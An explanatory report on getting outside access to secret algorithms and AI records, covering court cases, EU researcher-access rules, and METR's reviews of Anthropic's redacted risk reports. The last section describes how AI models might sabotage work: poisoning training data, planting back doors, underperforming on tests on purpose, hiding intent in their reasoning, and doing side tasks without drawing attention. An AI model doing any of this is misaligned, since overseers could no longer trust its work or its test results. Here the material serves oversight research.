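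The court let the government rely on more grounds than the transparency council had accepted. By then these included "economic and monetary policy", an odd reason to withhold a program that checks who gets a discount. Civio had objected to the additions, but Spanish law lets either side raise new arguments in court. The judges considered the government's whole case and still ruled against it.

The intellectual property claim was weaker than Perlin's, because the government was not competing with anyone to sell eligibility checks. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) called it "an excuse". The security claim had more substance, because a leak of data such as the addresses of people fleeing violent partners could put lives at risk. But the report came from the unit that ran BOSCO, and its argument about unknown flaws would apply to almost any government program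 that handles sensitive data. Keeping the code secret also leaves the flaws in place. An outside security review before release could have found and fixed some of them.

As a compromise, Spanish law lets a public body remove the protected parts of a document and release the rest. Civio asked, as a fallback, for only the code that decides who is eligible, but the government replied that its objections covered the whole program. A protective order instead lets a few people see everything. Auditors will usually prefer this, because code outside the eligibility check can also cause a wrong decision, for example by misreading an applicant's tax record.

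### Showing the alleged secret to a judge

A judge needs to know what the secret is to balance secrecy against access. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet gave some information but withheld the rest as a trade secret.

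The court held that a company in this position must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court handling the case. That body then weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The company has to explain to the customer, in terms an ordinary person can follow, which personal data it used and how. It does not necessarily have to hand over the algorithm, and a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the company might only need to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

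This rule prevents a company from winning just by calling something a secret. It would have helped with the trade secret claims in section 1, where outsiders had to take the owner's word. A judge who reads the withheld material can decide whether a formula is commercially valuable and how much of it the customer needs, but would be unlikely to find a coding error in TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. In *Pickett*, an expert for the other side would examine the code. A regulator with technical staff could both judge the secrecy claim and carry out the audit. Otherwise the court will need an independent expert bound to secrecy.

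### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. A federal court in New York has combined 16 of these lawsuits. The news organisations wanted records of ChatGPT's answers, partly to find out how often it reproduces their articles. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations. It proposed a sample of 20 million, but wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work (National Law Review, 2026). The news organisations asked for all 20 million.

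This dispute arose in the discovery stage of a copyright case, when each side obtains evidence from the other, and nobody is using the records to assess whether ChatGPT is dangerous. But an auditor measuring how often a chatbot gives harmful medical advice would need the same kind of records, and the chatbot's owner could raise the same objection about users' privacy. The rulings show how a court tested that objection and which safeguards it considered sufficient.

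OpenAI planned to de-identify the conversations by removing details, such as names, that point to a particular person. OpenAI (2025) told the court in a letter that this would not make them anonymous. The process was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, confidential source code or trading strategies. OpenAI also argued that a protective order did not justify letting the plaintiffs' lawyers and consultants read millions of irrelevant conversations, and that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages under such an order.

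The letter also accused the Times of inconsistency, because the newspaper had resisted producing 82,150 of its own ChatGPT records, citing the burden and the private information in them. OpenAI quoted the news organisations' estimate that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations were likely to contain relevant output, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

This is OpenAI's best argument, but the rarity of relevant conversations is also a reason for a large sample. The parties had discussed Cochran's formula, a standard way to work out how many records are needed to estimate a proportion:

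n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here n is the number of records, p the expected proportion, e the acceptable error, and z a constant set by the confidence level (1.96 for 95 percent). A researcher needs about 6.4 million conversations to estimate a rate of 0.006 percent to within a tenth of its value, and about 38 million for a rate of 0.001 percent. A sample of 20 million is therefore a reasonable size for measuring something this rare, though who should read it is a separate question.

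OpenAI offered to run the search itself, matching sequences of words against the plaintiffs' articles and handing over the hits. If the search worked, the plaintiffs could divide the number of hits by 20 million to get the rate without reading anyone's medical history. But a search for matching words misses paraphrases, and the plaintiffs could not see what it had missed. Researchers who relied on Facebook's data also could not see what was missing from it.

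On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in *In re OpenAI*. She wrote that the company had not explained why the protective order and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" would not protect its users. She also cited a similar case in which Anthropic was to hand over a sample of five million records. A week later, OpenAI replied by letter that Anthropic had volunteered the full sample, so the judge in that case never had to decide whether to compel it. This was a fair criticism of the comparison, but Wang kept to her decision in a second order.

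District Judge Sidney Stein upheld both orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang had relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order. It also reports that conversations without any of the plaintiffs' content could matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, which relies on the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. For example, a conversation that quotes no newspaper might still show whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading one.

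OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, which Stein distinguished on the ground that ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily. The users had not, however, given them to a newspaper's lawyers. Stein asked only whether Wang had made a clear error or misapplied the law, rather than deciding the question afresh. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

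The court did not address OpenAI's point about private details that don't identify anyone directly in its orders. Someone who describes a rare illness, a job and a small town may be recognisable without a name. OpenAI said in its letter that if it had to produce everything, it would try to strengthen the de-identification and would need about two more weeks. This suggests that better de-identification was possible. The court could also have had the plaintiffs' experts search the conversations in a secure environment.

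The plaintiffs later won access to many more records. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before it introduced a filter that stops ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. An auditor might also want records from before a fix, because later ones show how the repaired system behaves and may reveal little about the earlier harm. Wang put off deciding on the plaintiffs' request to punish OpenAI.

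### When the owner runs the inspection room

Inspectors can lose their work in a secure environment, as happened earlier in the same case. To let the news organisations search its training data, OpenAI set up two virtual machines, simulated computers running on its own equipment. Partway through, the plaintiffs' programs and search results disappeared from one of them. Cen and colleagues report that the Times had by then spent more than 150 hours gathering evidence. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper use of the machines.

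The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its training data. They then sent formal requests that OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million separate questions, and OpenAI objected to the burden. Under the later compromise, OpenAI searches the data for web addresses and six-word sequences that the plaintiffs supply. This saves the plaintiffs work, but it can miss articles that other websites republished in altered form.

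An auditor who works on an owner's machines can reduce these risks by agreeing in advance who keeps backups and who may change the system. The auditor should also keep an independent log of its searches. These precautions take little effort and would make it easier to establish who was at fault if data disappeared.

### Limits of court-ordered access

Unlike most auditors, a judge can compel an owner to hand over evidence and can punish anyone who leaks it. An auditor without legal backing has to negotiate. In *Pickett*, negotiation failed even though both sides said they would accept a protective order. The trial court postponed oral argument at least seven times while the lawyers tried to agree on terms.

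Discovery covers only the evidence that bears on a legal claim. A copyright lawyer who notices dangerous medical advice in the ChatGPT records has no duty to investigate it, and the protective order limits what the lawyer may do with the records. Confidential inspection can also settle a case without informing the public. People learned about FST's hidden step only after a court made the code public. An audit agreement should therefore state which findings the auditor may publish and which material must stay secret.

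### A three-part test for access

Judges have reached opposite conclusions about the same software, as the eighteen refusals over TrueAllele show. Cen and colleagues propose a test that would make such decisions more consistent. They are concerned with the "privatization of proof", in which companies control the evidence needed to bring a claim against them. They say one side may lack the other's expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure, as well as its models, data, documents and usage records.

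In the first step, the court compares what each side has. It refuses the request if the party asking could already prove its claim, or if it could not prove the claim even with everything the owner has. The second step is a comparison of two ratios:

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access

The benefit is what the requesting party would otherwise have to spend to get equivalent access. The risk is the owner's potential financial loss, weighted by its likelihood. Minimum access is the least that the requesting party needs to reproduce the basis of its legal claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as good as that of minimum access. In the third step, the owner may offer an alternative, provided it lets the requesting party prove the same thing and doesn't worsen the ratio.

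The news organisations in the ChatGPT dispute would pass the first step of this test. They can find out whether ChatGPT will reproduce an article by prompting it themselves, but not how often it does so for ordinary users. They could learn that from OpenAI's records.

The second step depends on what counts as the minimum. Suppose it is the roughly 1,200 conversations that OpenAI's search might find. Relevant conversations are so rare that anyone trying to collect 1,200 of them independently would have to gather about 20 million conversations. The two disclosures would therefore provide about the same benefit, but handing over 20 million conversations is riskier. The request would have the worse ratio of benefit to risk, so the test would reject what both judges allowed.

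If the plaintiffs need the full sample to measure the rate reliably and answer the fair use defence, then the requested access is the minimum, the ratios are equal, and the request passes automatically. The formula therefore doesn't resolve the dispute, because the parties disagree about how much evidence the claim requires, and the court has to settle that before it can calculate the ratios.

The test also measures risk in money lost by the owner, but OpenAI's objection was about harm to its users. If a consultant read about a user's illness and nobody found out, the user would lose privacy at no cost to OpenAI. The formula would need a separate term for harm to third parties. It also compares only ratios, so a very large risk can pass if the benefit is large enough. This may be acceptable for a trade secret but is harder to defend for dangerous technical details, where a single leak could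 hurt many people.

The third step is more useful because it makes the owner show that its alternative would work. Cybergenetics' inspection terms would fail this step, since an expert who cannot run the code cannot check whether it implements the published method. OpenAI's search would fail if the plaintiffs needed evidence about conversations that contained none of their text. Under the test, an owner that considers any disclosure too dangerous can instead keep the material and let the court assume that it would have supported the other side.

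Auditors could adapt this step outside a lawsuit. With no legal claim to define the minimum, the owner and the auditor would have to agree on the question the audit must answer. An owner that then refused access could propose another way to answer it. If the owner offered no workable alternative, the auditor could report that it could not confirm the owner's claim.

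## The European Union's data access rules for researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, lets some researchers obtain a company's data without a lawsuit or the company's consent. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 40, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 40 DSA*, requires the companies that run them to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections or minors. Many of these risks depend on AI systems that recommend or remove posts, so researchers can use Article 40 to audit those systems.

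The article creates three access tiers. Regulators have the deepest access. The European Commission (the EU's executive) and national authorities can demand the data they need to check compliance, and can make a company explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Vetted academics can obtain specified non-public data. A wider group of researchers can obtain data that is already public in a form they can analyse.

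### Two routes for researchers

The route to public data has been open since 2023. It covers data that anyone can see on the platform, in real time where technically possible. Researchers don't need a university post, and people at nonprofit organisations qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and need it for their study. Researchers apply directly to the company, which decides whether they qualify. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that it cannot apply on a researcher's behalf.

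When researchers request non-public data, the Digital Services Coordinator, a public authority in each EU country, vets them in the country where the platform has its EU base. For most of the largest platforms, that authority is Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants must meet the conditions for public data and also belong to a research organisation, use the data only to study systemic risks or the measures against them, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Newsrooms and campaign groups that are not research organisations cannot use this route. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin notes that researchers outside the EU can apply if they study risks within the EU.

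*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which the European Commission adopted under the DSA, sets out the detailed procedure for giving researchers access to non-public data. It took effect on 29 October 2025.

### A study of self-harm videos

Suppose a team at a German university wants to know whether a video platform based in Ireland promotes self-harm content to minors. The team could learn from public data which self-harm videos exist, but not which of them the algorithm recommended to 15-year-olds. The team therefore needs non-public data, and must explain why public data would not be enough.

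The regulation gives examples of data that researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw, the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform gives different versions of a feature to different users. The team might request six months of viewing histories from accounts registered to minors and compare the recommendations each account received before and after its user first watched a self-harm video. A/B tests could provide stronger evidence of cause. If the platform had randomly given some teenagers a version of the algorithm that put less weight on watch time, and they saw fewer self-harm videos, the weighting would be the likely reason.

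To help researchers choose what to request, each platform must publish a data catalogue that describes the data it holds, how the data is structured and how the platform suggests giving access to it. The catalogue should cover data about the risks that the platform identified in its annual assessments and the steps it took against them, and the platform must keep it up to date. The catalogue need not be complete, but researchers may request data it omits, so a platform cannot block access to a data set simply by leaving it out.

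In a September keynote, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described the catalogues as underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). *Puppets or partners?* (2026) raises the related problem that applicants must justify the exact data they want, but may not know enough about what the platform holds to specify it. Cen and colleagues described the same problem arising in lawsuits.

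The team applies through an EU website. It must prove its affiliation, declare its independence and funding, and explain why it needs each kind of data for the period requested. It must also identify the privacy and security risks and describe its precautions. Addressing these risks will be the hardest part of the self-harm study, because a viewing history can reveal a child's mental health. The team could strengthen its case by asking for random codes instead of usernames and by not requesting private messages.

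The researchers may file with the German coordinator, which gives an initial opinion, but the Irish coordinator decides. It has 80 working days and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand that sets the dates and terms of access. It also publishes a summary, so other researchers can learn what data they might obtain and on what terms.

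The coordinator chooses how the platform will provide the data. The platform might send it to the university, or the researchers might have to work in a secure environment run by the platform or a third party. For children's viewing histories, a secure environment seems more likely. If one is used, the coordinator must obtain documents attesting that the operator gives each researcher a separate login, limits them to the approved data, logs their access and supplies enough computing power. But if the platform runs the environment, it also keeps the logs, so a third party would be a better operator for a study that might embarrass the platform.

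The platform must supply the codebooks and other documentation that researchers need to understand the data. It cannot restrict standard analysis tools in ways that hinder the research unless the reasoned request specifies those restrictions. The researchers must publish their results within a reasonable time while protecting users' personal data. Neither the Act nor the regulation gives the platform a right to approve the paper, though the coordinator may consider a proposed non-disclosure agreement when it sets the terms. If the researchers stop meeting the conditions, the coordinator can end their access, but must first let them respond.

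### When a platform objects

A platform that receives a reasoned request has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change it. The platform can give as its reason only that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would cause "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

A platform that objects must propose at least one alternative, either another way to provide the same data or different data that is "appropriate and sufficient" for the purpose of the request. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. This step is already law in the EU, and Cen and colleagues proposed a similar one for American courts.

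In the self-harm study, the platform might object that the viewing histories contain the score its algorithm gave each video, which a competitor could use to work out how the algorithm ranks content. It might offer weekly totals of self-harm views by age group instead, but the team could not tell from these whether watching one self-harm video leads the algorithm to recommend more of them to the same child. It would be better to keep the individual histories but replace the exact scores with the order in which the videos appeared. The team could still answer its question, and the platform would reveal less about its formula.

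The coordinator has to consider whether the platform has given evidence of the vulnerability it claims, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the existing access terms reduce that risk. The last factor matters most for trade secrets, because a secure environment may remove most of the risk the platform describes. The European Commission adds in the regulation's explanatory notes that commercial considerations are a reason to change the means of access rather than an automatic reason to refuse it. If the platform says it lacks the data, the coordinator considers whether it has justified that claim, for example by explaining that the data is encrypted, and whether the problem is temporary.

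A weakness of this procedure is that a platform can offer "other data" that looks adequate but would ruin the study. The researchers are the people most likely to notice, yet the coordinator only has to inform them of the objection. Asking them for information and consulting independent experts are both optional. The rules deal better with stalling, because if a platform fails to answer the coordinator's questions, the coordinator still decides on time with the information it has.

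Users' privacy is not a separate ground for objecting. The coordinator examines privacy earlier, when vetting the researchers and setting the terms. The regulation also specifies that a reasoned request creates a legal obligation under the GDPR, which gives the platform a legal basis for sharing the requested personal data. A platform would therefore struggle to argue that privacy law forbids it to comply. It could still try to argue that some user data, such as private messages, is confidential information.

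A platform that loses can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and may invite the researchers to join if it accepts. Both sides must agree on an impartial mediator with relevant expertise. Mediation cannot bind the coordinator, and if it fails, the coordinator's decision stands. The platform can also go to court at any point. The longest path without a court case would look like this:

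| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| Platform objects and proposes an alternative | 15 days |
| Coordinator rules on the objection | 15 days |
| Platform requests mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

These limits add up to about 33 weeks, not counting holidays, extensions or the time the platform needs to prepare the data. That wait is tolerable for a study of long-term harm to teenagers but too long for one meant to detect manipulation during an election campaign.

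### The first applications

Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the EU website opened. The team, two computer scientists and one legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that they could not get reliably through TikTok's existing research tools, and for non-public data, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

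The Irish coordinator refused the application on 19 February 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that it failed five of the seven conditions. The coordinator found that the applicants had not proved their status as researchers, said enough about their commercial independence, shown that they could keep the data secure, justified the data and time frames they requested, or explained what they could publish without exposing personal data.

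Some of these failures concern real risks, but at least one was a formality. Both universities employed the applicants full time, but their proof of employment was not in an official language of the Irish authority. The applicants had filed with the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply. A request for a translation would have easily fixed this problem, but the application would still have failed.

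Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, and now advise researchers to treat it as a legal filing by the whole university, with help from its lawyers and its data protection and security officers. They also defend strict vetting because the data is so sensitive. That is a fair argument for high security standards, but strict vetting favours universities that can spare the staff. Goanta and Iamnitchi also warn that peer reviewers may be unable to check a study if nobody outside the team may see its data.

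By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission described them as under assessment, so the count may leave out applications that coordinators had already refused. Bruns records that Weller, in a keynote on 16 September, said none had yet been approved. Almost 11 months after the route opened, nobody outside the platforms had obtained non-public data through it, and no platform had needed to use the objection procedure.

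Weller also said that coordinators went through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. This may prevent refusals over missing paperwork, but it adds to the delay. Researchers who want to compare platforms must apply separately for each one. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) had predicted a slow start because researchers, officials and platforms would use different language and expect different things. If those differences are the main cause of the delay, later applications should move faster, since coordinators have now published guidance that the first applicants lacked.

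There is also disagreement about what researchers may ask for. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated, anonymised and predefined data sets. That narrow reading of "data" is hard to reconcile with the regulation's examples, which include individual viewing histories and records of changes to moderation systems. But the examples are in the explanatory notes rather than the binding articles, so a platform may still argue for the narrow reading in court.

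### Fines over public data

Enforcement has so far focused on public data, where the company itself decides who gets access. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches: the deceptive design of X's paid blue checkmark, an advertising archive that was not transparent enough, and the failure to give researchers access to public data.

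On researcher access, the Commission concluded that researchers could no longer get the data independently and that X had filled its own application process with obstacles. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 90 working days to fix the problems with its archive and researcher access. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected. X could also face periodic penalties if it fails to comply, which may matter more than a single fine to a company that can afford one.

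On 24 October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also broken transparency rules, including those on researcher access, according to PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations*. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case before the company has defended itself. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

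Researchers' complaints help explain why the Commission has acted. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) finds that most platforms require a formal application, and often extensive contracts, before they provide public data. Platforms have refused requests by arguing that the research did not contribute exclusively to understanding systemic risks in the EU. The Act requires researchers to use the data solely for research that contributes to this understanding, so a study of political advertising can meet this condition even if it also adds to a general theory of persuasion.

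There is no reliable public measure of how often platforms refuse researchers' data requests. The *DSA40 Data Access Tracker* collects researchers' accounts of their requests, and its organisers started it after hearing more reports of rejections and delays. Researchers with a complaint may be more likely to respond, so the tracker is better suited to documenting refusals than to estimating their rate. Platforms now report to the EU how many requests they receive and approve, but they have an incentive to count in ways that make them look good. Comparing the two sources for the same platform would be more informative than using either alone.

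### What platforms sell and what they share

*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) compares how X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta treated researchers and business customers from January 2018 to December 2024, before the vetted route opened. It uses platform policies, technical documentation and researchers' experiences to assess each platform on four points: how much data it made available before and after new restrictions, how researchers applied, what commercial partners received, and how well its rules matched the DSA.

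X had changed its access terms the most. It ended free access in February 2023, then charged $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 a month for two million, while commercial partners could buy complete data streams for about $42,000 a month. Reddit charged researchers about $12,000 a year and had a data-sharing deal with OpenAI. Reddit's separate programme for researchers approved about 34 percent of applications, limited historical data to six months and required Reddit staff to review papers before publication. Meta charged approved academics nothing, but in August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, which the Ad Observatory team had used. TikTok offered researchers a selective service whose data had known quality problems.

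Burnat and Davidson conclude that platforms restricted researchers for economic rather than ethical reasons. The evidence doesn't quite prove this, because a company can sincerely worry about privacy while also wanting to be paid, and a business partner may have signed a contract with heavy penalties for misuse. But X's prices weaken a privacy defence, since charging a researcher $5,000 for two million posts does nothing to protect the people who wrote them. The commercial deals also suggest that these companies know how to share data under controlled conditions.

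Their ratings of legal compliance are less reliable than their evidence of what platforms charged and allowed. Reddit did not come under the DSA's rules for very large platforms until August 2026, so it had no duty under Article 40 during the period they studied. Several of their citations also don't match the Act. For example, they describe Article 40(6) as a rule on historical data, but it requires a platform that objects to a request to propose an alternative.

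### Privacy and cost

While the EU was preparing the rules, the platforms argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it negligently. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. This answers the objection for public posts, but not for the viewing histories in the self-harm study, which a platform might have good reason never to sell. Cambridge Analytica got its data from an academic, so the fear of careless or dishonest researchers has some basis. Under Article 40, the coordinators vet the researchers and the security of each project. They had approved no one by September, which suggests that they were not granting access automatically.

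Cost is harder to assess because no platform had yet had to fulfil a request for non-public data. A UK dispute gives some idea of the argument. X, Meta and TikTok challenged demands from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, for data on content moderation. X called them "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator, according to *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026). All three companies lost because they failed to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

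Under Article 40, a platform cannot object to a request solely because it is expensive. The coordinator is supposed to prevent excessive requests by checking that the data is necessary and proportionate to the research. By May there had been 49 applications across about 25 designated companies, so the total burden looks modest, though one request for years of individual histories could take engineers a long time to fulfil. Platforms might reasonably ask for a clearer way to raise concerns about cost before the coordinator issues a request, since they know best how much work it would take.

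These rules will soon apply to ChatGPT, a general-purpose AI product. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and it must comply with the additional rules by the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The DSA has no category for large AI services, and the EU regulates the underlying models mainly through its separate AI Act. But researchers studying how often ChatGPT gives harmful medical advice could request a sample of conversations without suing OpenAI. A coordinator may then have to decide whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT never searched the web.

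## METR's reviews of redacted AI risk reports

The EU's rules give researchers a legal right to seek data from platforms, but outside scrutiny of the most advanced AI models still depends largely on what developers agree to. In one voluntary arrangement, a developer writes a report on the risks of its own models and redacts sensitive passages before publishing it. An outside reviewer reads the full text and tells the public whether the redactions were fair. METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports this way.

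### The pilot review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's own models might commit sabotage, for example by poisoning the training data of later models or hiding back doors in code. It concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, and describes what the reviewers had to work with. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a full draft, along with the proposed redactions and the wording that would replace them. It also shared:

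- a review of the draft by its own stress-testing team, in full and redacted versions
- sample data from its earlier tests of how the models behave
- the internal evidence it had used to rule that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of its thresholds for dangerous autonomy

METR questioned staff in writing and on calls, and later interviewed an employee one-to-one. It also had permission to ask Apollo Research what it had noticed while testing an early version of Opus 4.

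This was mostly outside-the-box access. METR had both versions of the report, so it could check that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred and that the redactions did not affect other parts of the text. METR's public confirmation of both points is an integrity attestation, which is a statement or technical proof that evidence is complete, unaltered, or redacted only as described.

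### Four criteria for judging redactions

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions by four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | METR's answer in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the developer remove, and how much? | Fairly small passages on data filtering, training methods, differences between models and internal research |
| Justification | Do the stated reasons hold up? | Yes. The passages could aid misuse or were commercially sensitive |
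| Balance | Is the trade-off between the developer's legitimate interests and public transparency reasonable? | Yes. Publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or even harmed it |
| Materiality | Does the removed text bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Two items mattered to METR's assessment: estimates of computing power and details of how two models differed |

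Judging justification and balance separately is useful because a developer can be wrong to remove even a commercially sensitive passage if the public needs the information badly enough.

Information is usually considered material if it could change a reader's conclusion. The criterion in the table is narrower because it concerns only the reviewer's disagreements. If a reviewer accepts a claim solely because of a passage the public cannot see, there is no disagreement, so a reviewer who followed the wording strictly would not mention the passage. In practice, METR applied a broader test and reported a case of this kind.

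### The compute estimate

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, based partly on an estimate of how much "effective compute" had grown between them. Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with fixed algorithms. For example, if a developer doubles its computation and its new algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute grows sixfold. A modest increase makes a sudden leap in dangerous abilities less likely. But the figure would also help rivals estimate how quickly Anthropic was improving.

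The estimate was important to METR's view of what Opus 4 could do, but METR still thought Anthropic was right to withhold it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information. Anthropic then added a statement to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers still didn't get the number, but they learned that part of the argument depended on it and that an outsider had seen it.

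METR could not directly verify the estimate. Anthropic at first gave little information about its method. It later explained how it had estimated the gains from better algorithms, and said whether Opus 4's final score on a coding test matched a projection from early in one stage of training. This let METR judge whether the estimate was plausible, but verifying it would probably have required training records. METR's approval of the redaction therefore doesn't mean that the hidden number was correct, though readers could easily assume it does.

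### The assurance checklist

Some of METR's conclusions depended on facts that only Anthropic knew. If a developer had trained a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, for instance, low scores on those tests would mean very little. So METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions to confirm or not, with a brief explanation for each. Several of them concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The main assumptions were that:

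- no training had silently reduced the capabilities that Anthropic's safety thresholds cover
- the model had no surprising features that METR didn't know about, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies
- the model did not do enough hidden computation between visible words to reason about something complex, such as whether to underperform on a test
- Anthropic had not trained the chain of thought to please human readers, or penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating
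- nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally
- Anthropic was not holding back anything else that researchers would consider essential

METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers so that anyone who knew of an error could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact those volunteers and other employees privately. METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the answers, but a single interview does very little to verify what a company says about itself.

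METR published the questions but not the answers, or even which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. It said only that it was currently unable to publish them. Commercial secrecy is the likely reason, because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement and full answers would have described training methods similar to those Anthropic had removed from its report. METR had used a similar checklist in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, said that the redactions included details of that checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

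A plain "confirmed" or "not confirmed" beside each item would probably have revealed little. In one important answer, Anthropic first indicated that there had been negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report, and METR cited the pressure as a reason to doubt that Opus 4 would reveal bad intentions in its reasoning. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, but without the follow-up it would have stayed private and METR would have relied on it.

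### Omissions that nobody marked

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied the same four criteria to a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that Anthropic should also have cited operational security as a reason for the public safety redaction, and that it could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR otherwise accepted the redactions, which had little effect on its conclusions.

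Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions privately. METR did not review whether those answers belonged in the public report, though some were informative. For example, one experiment tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. METR was able to publish this exchange, but the four criteria had not required anyone to look for such information.

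The same gap was wider in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, so METR could not apply the criteria. But the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, especially a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer respondents could choose was a chance below 50 percent, which could mean 2 percent or 45 percent.

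Five people had initially given a less sceptical answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR called the published summary inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the months people had already spent using the model. It did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to establish this conclusion.

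A reviewer who looked only at marked redactions would have missed the survey error. A developer can also keep information from readers by summarising it badly or leaving it out of the first draft, and neither shows up as a redaction. Reviewers therefore need the underlying evidence as well as the unredacted report.

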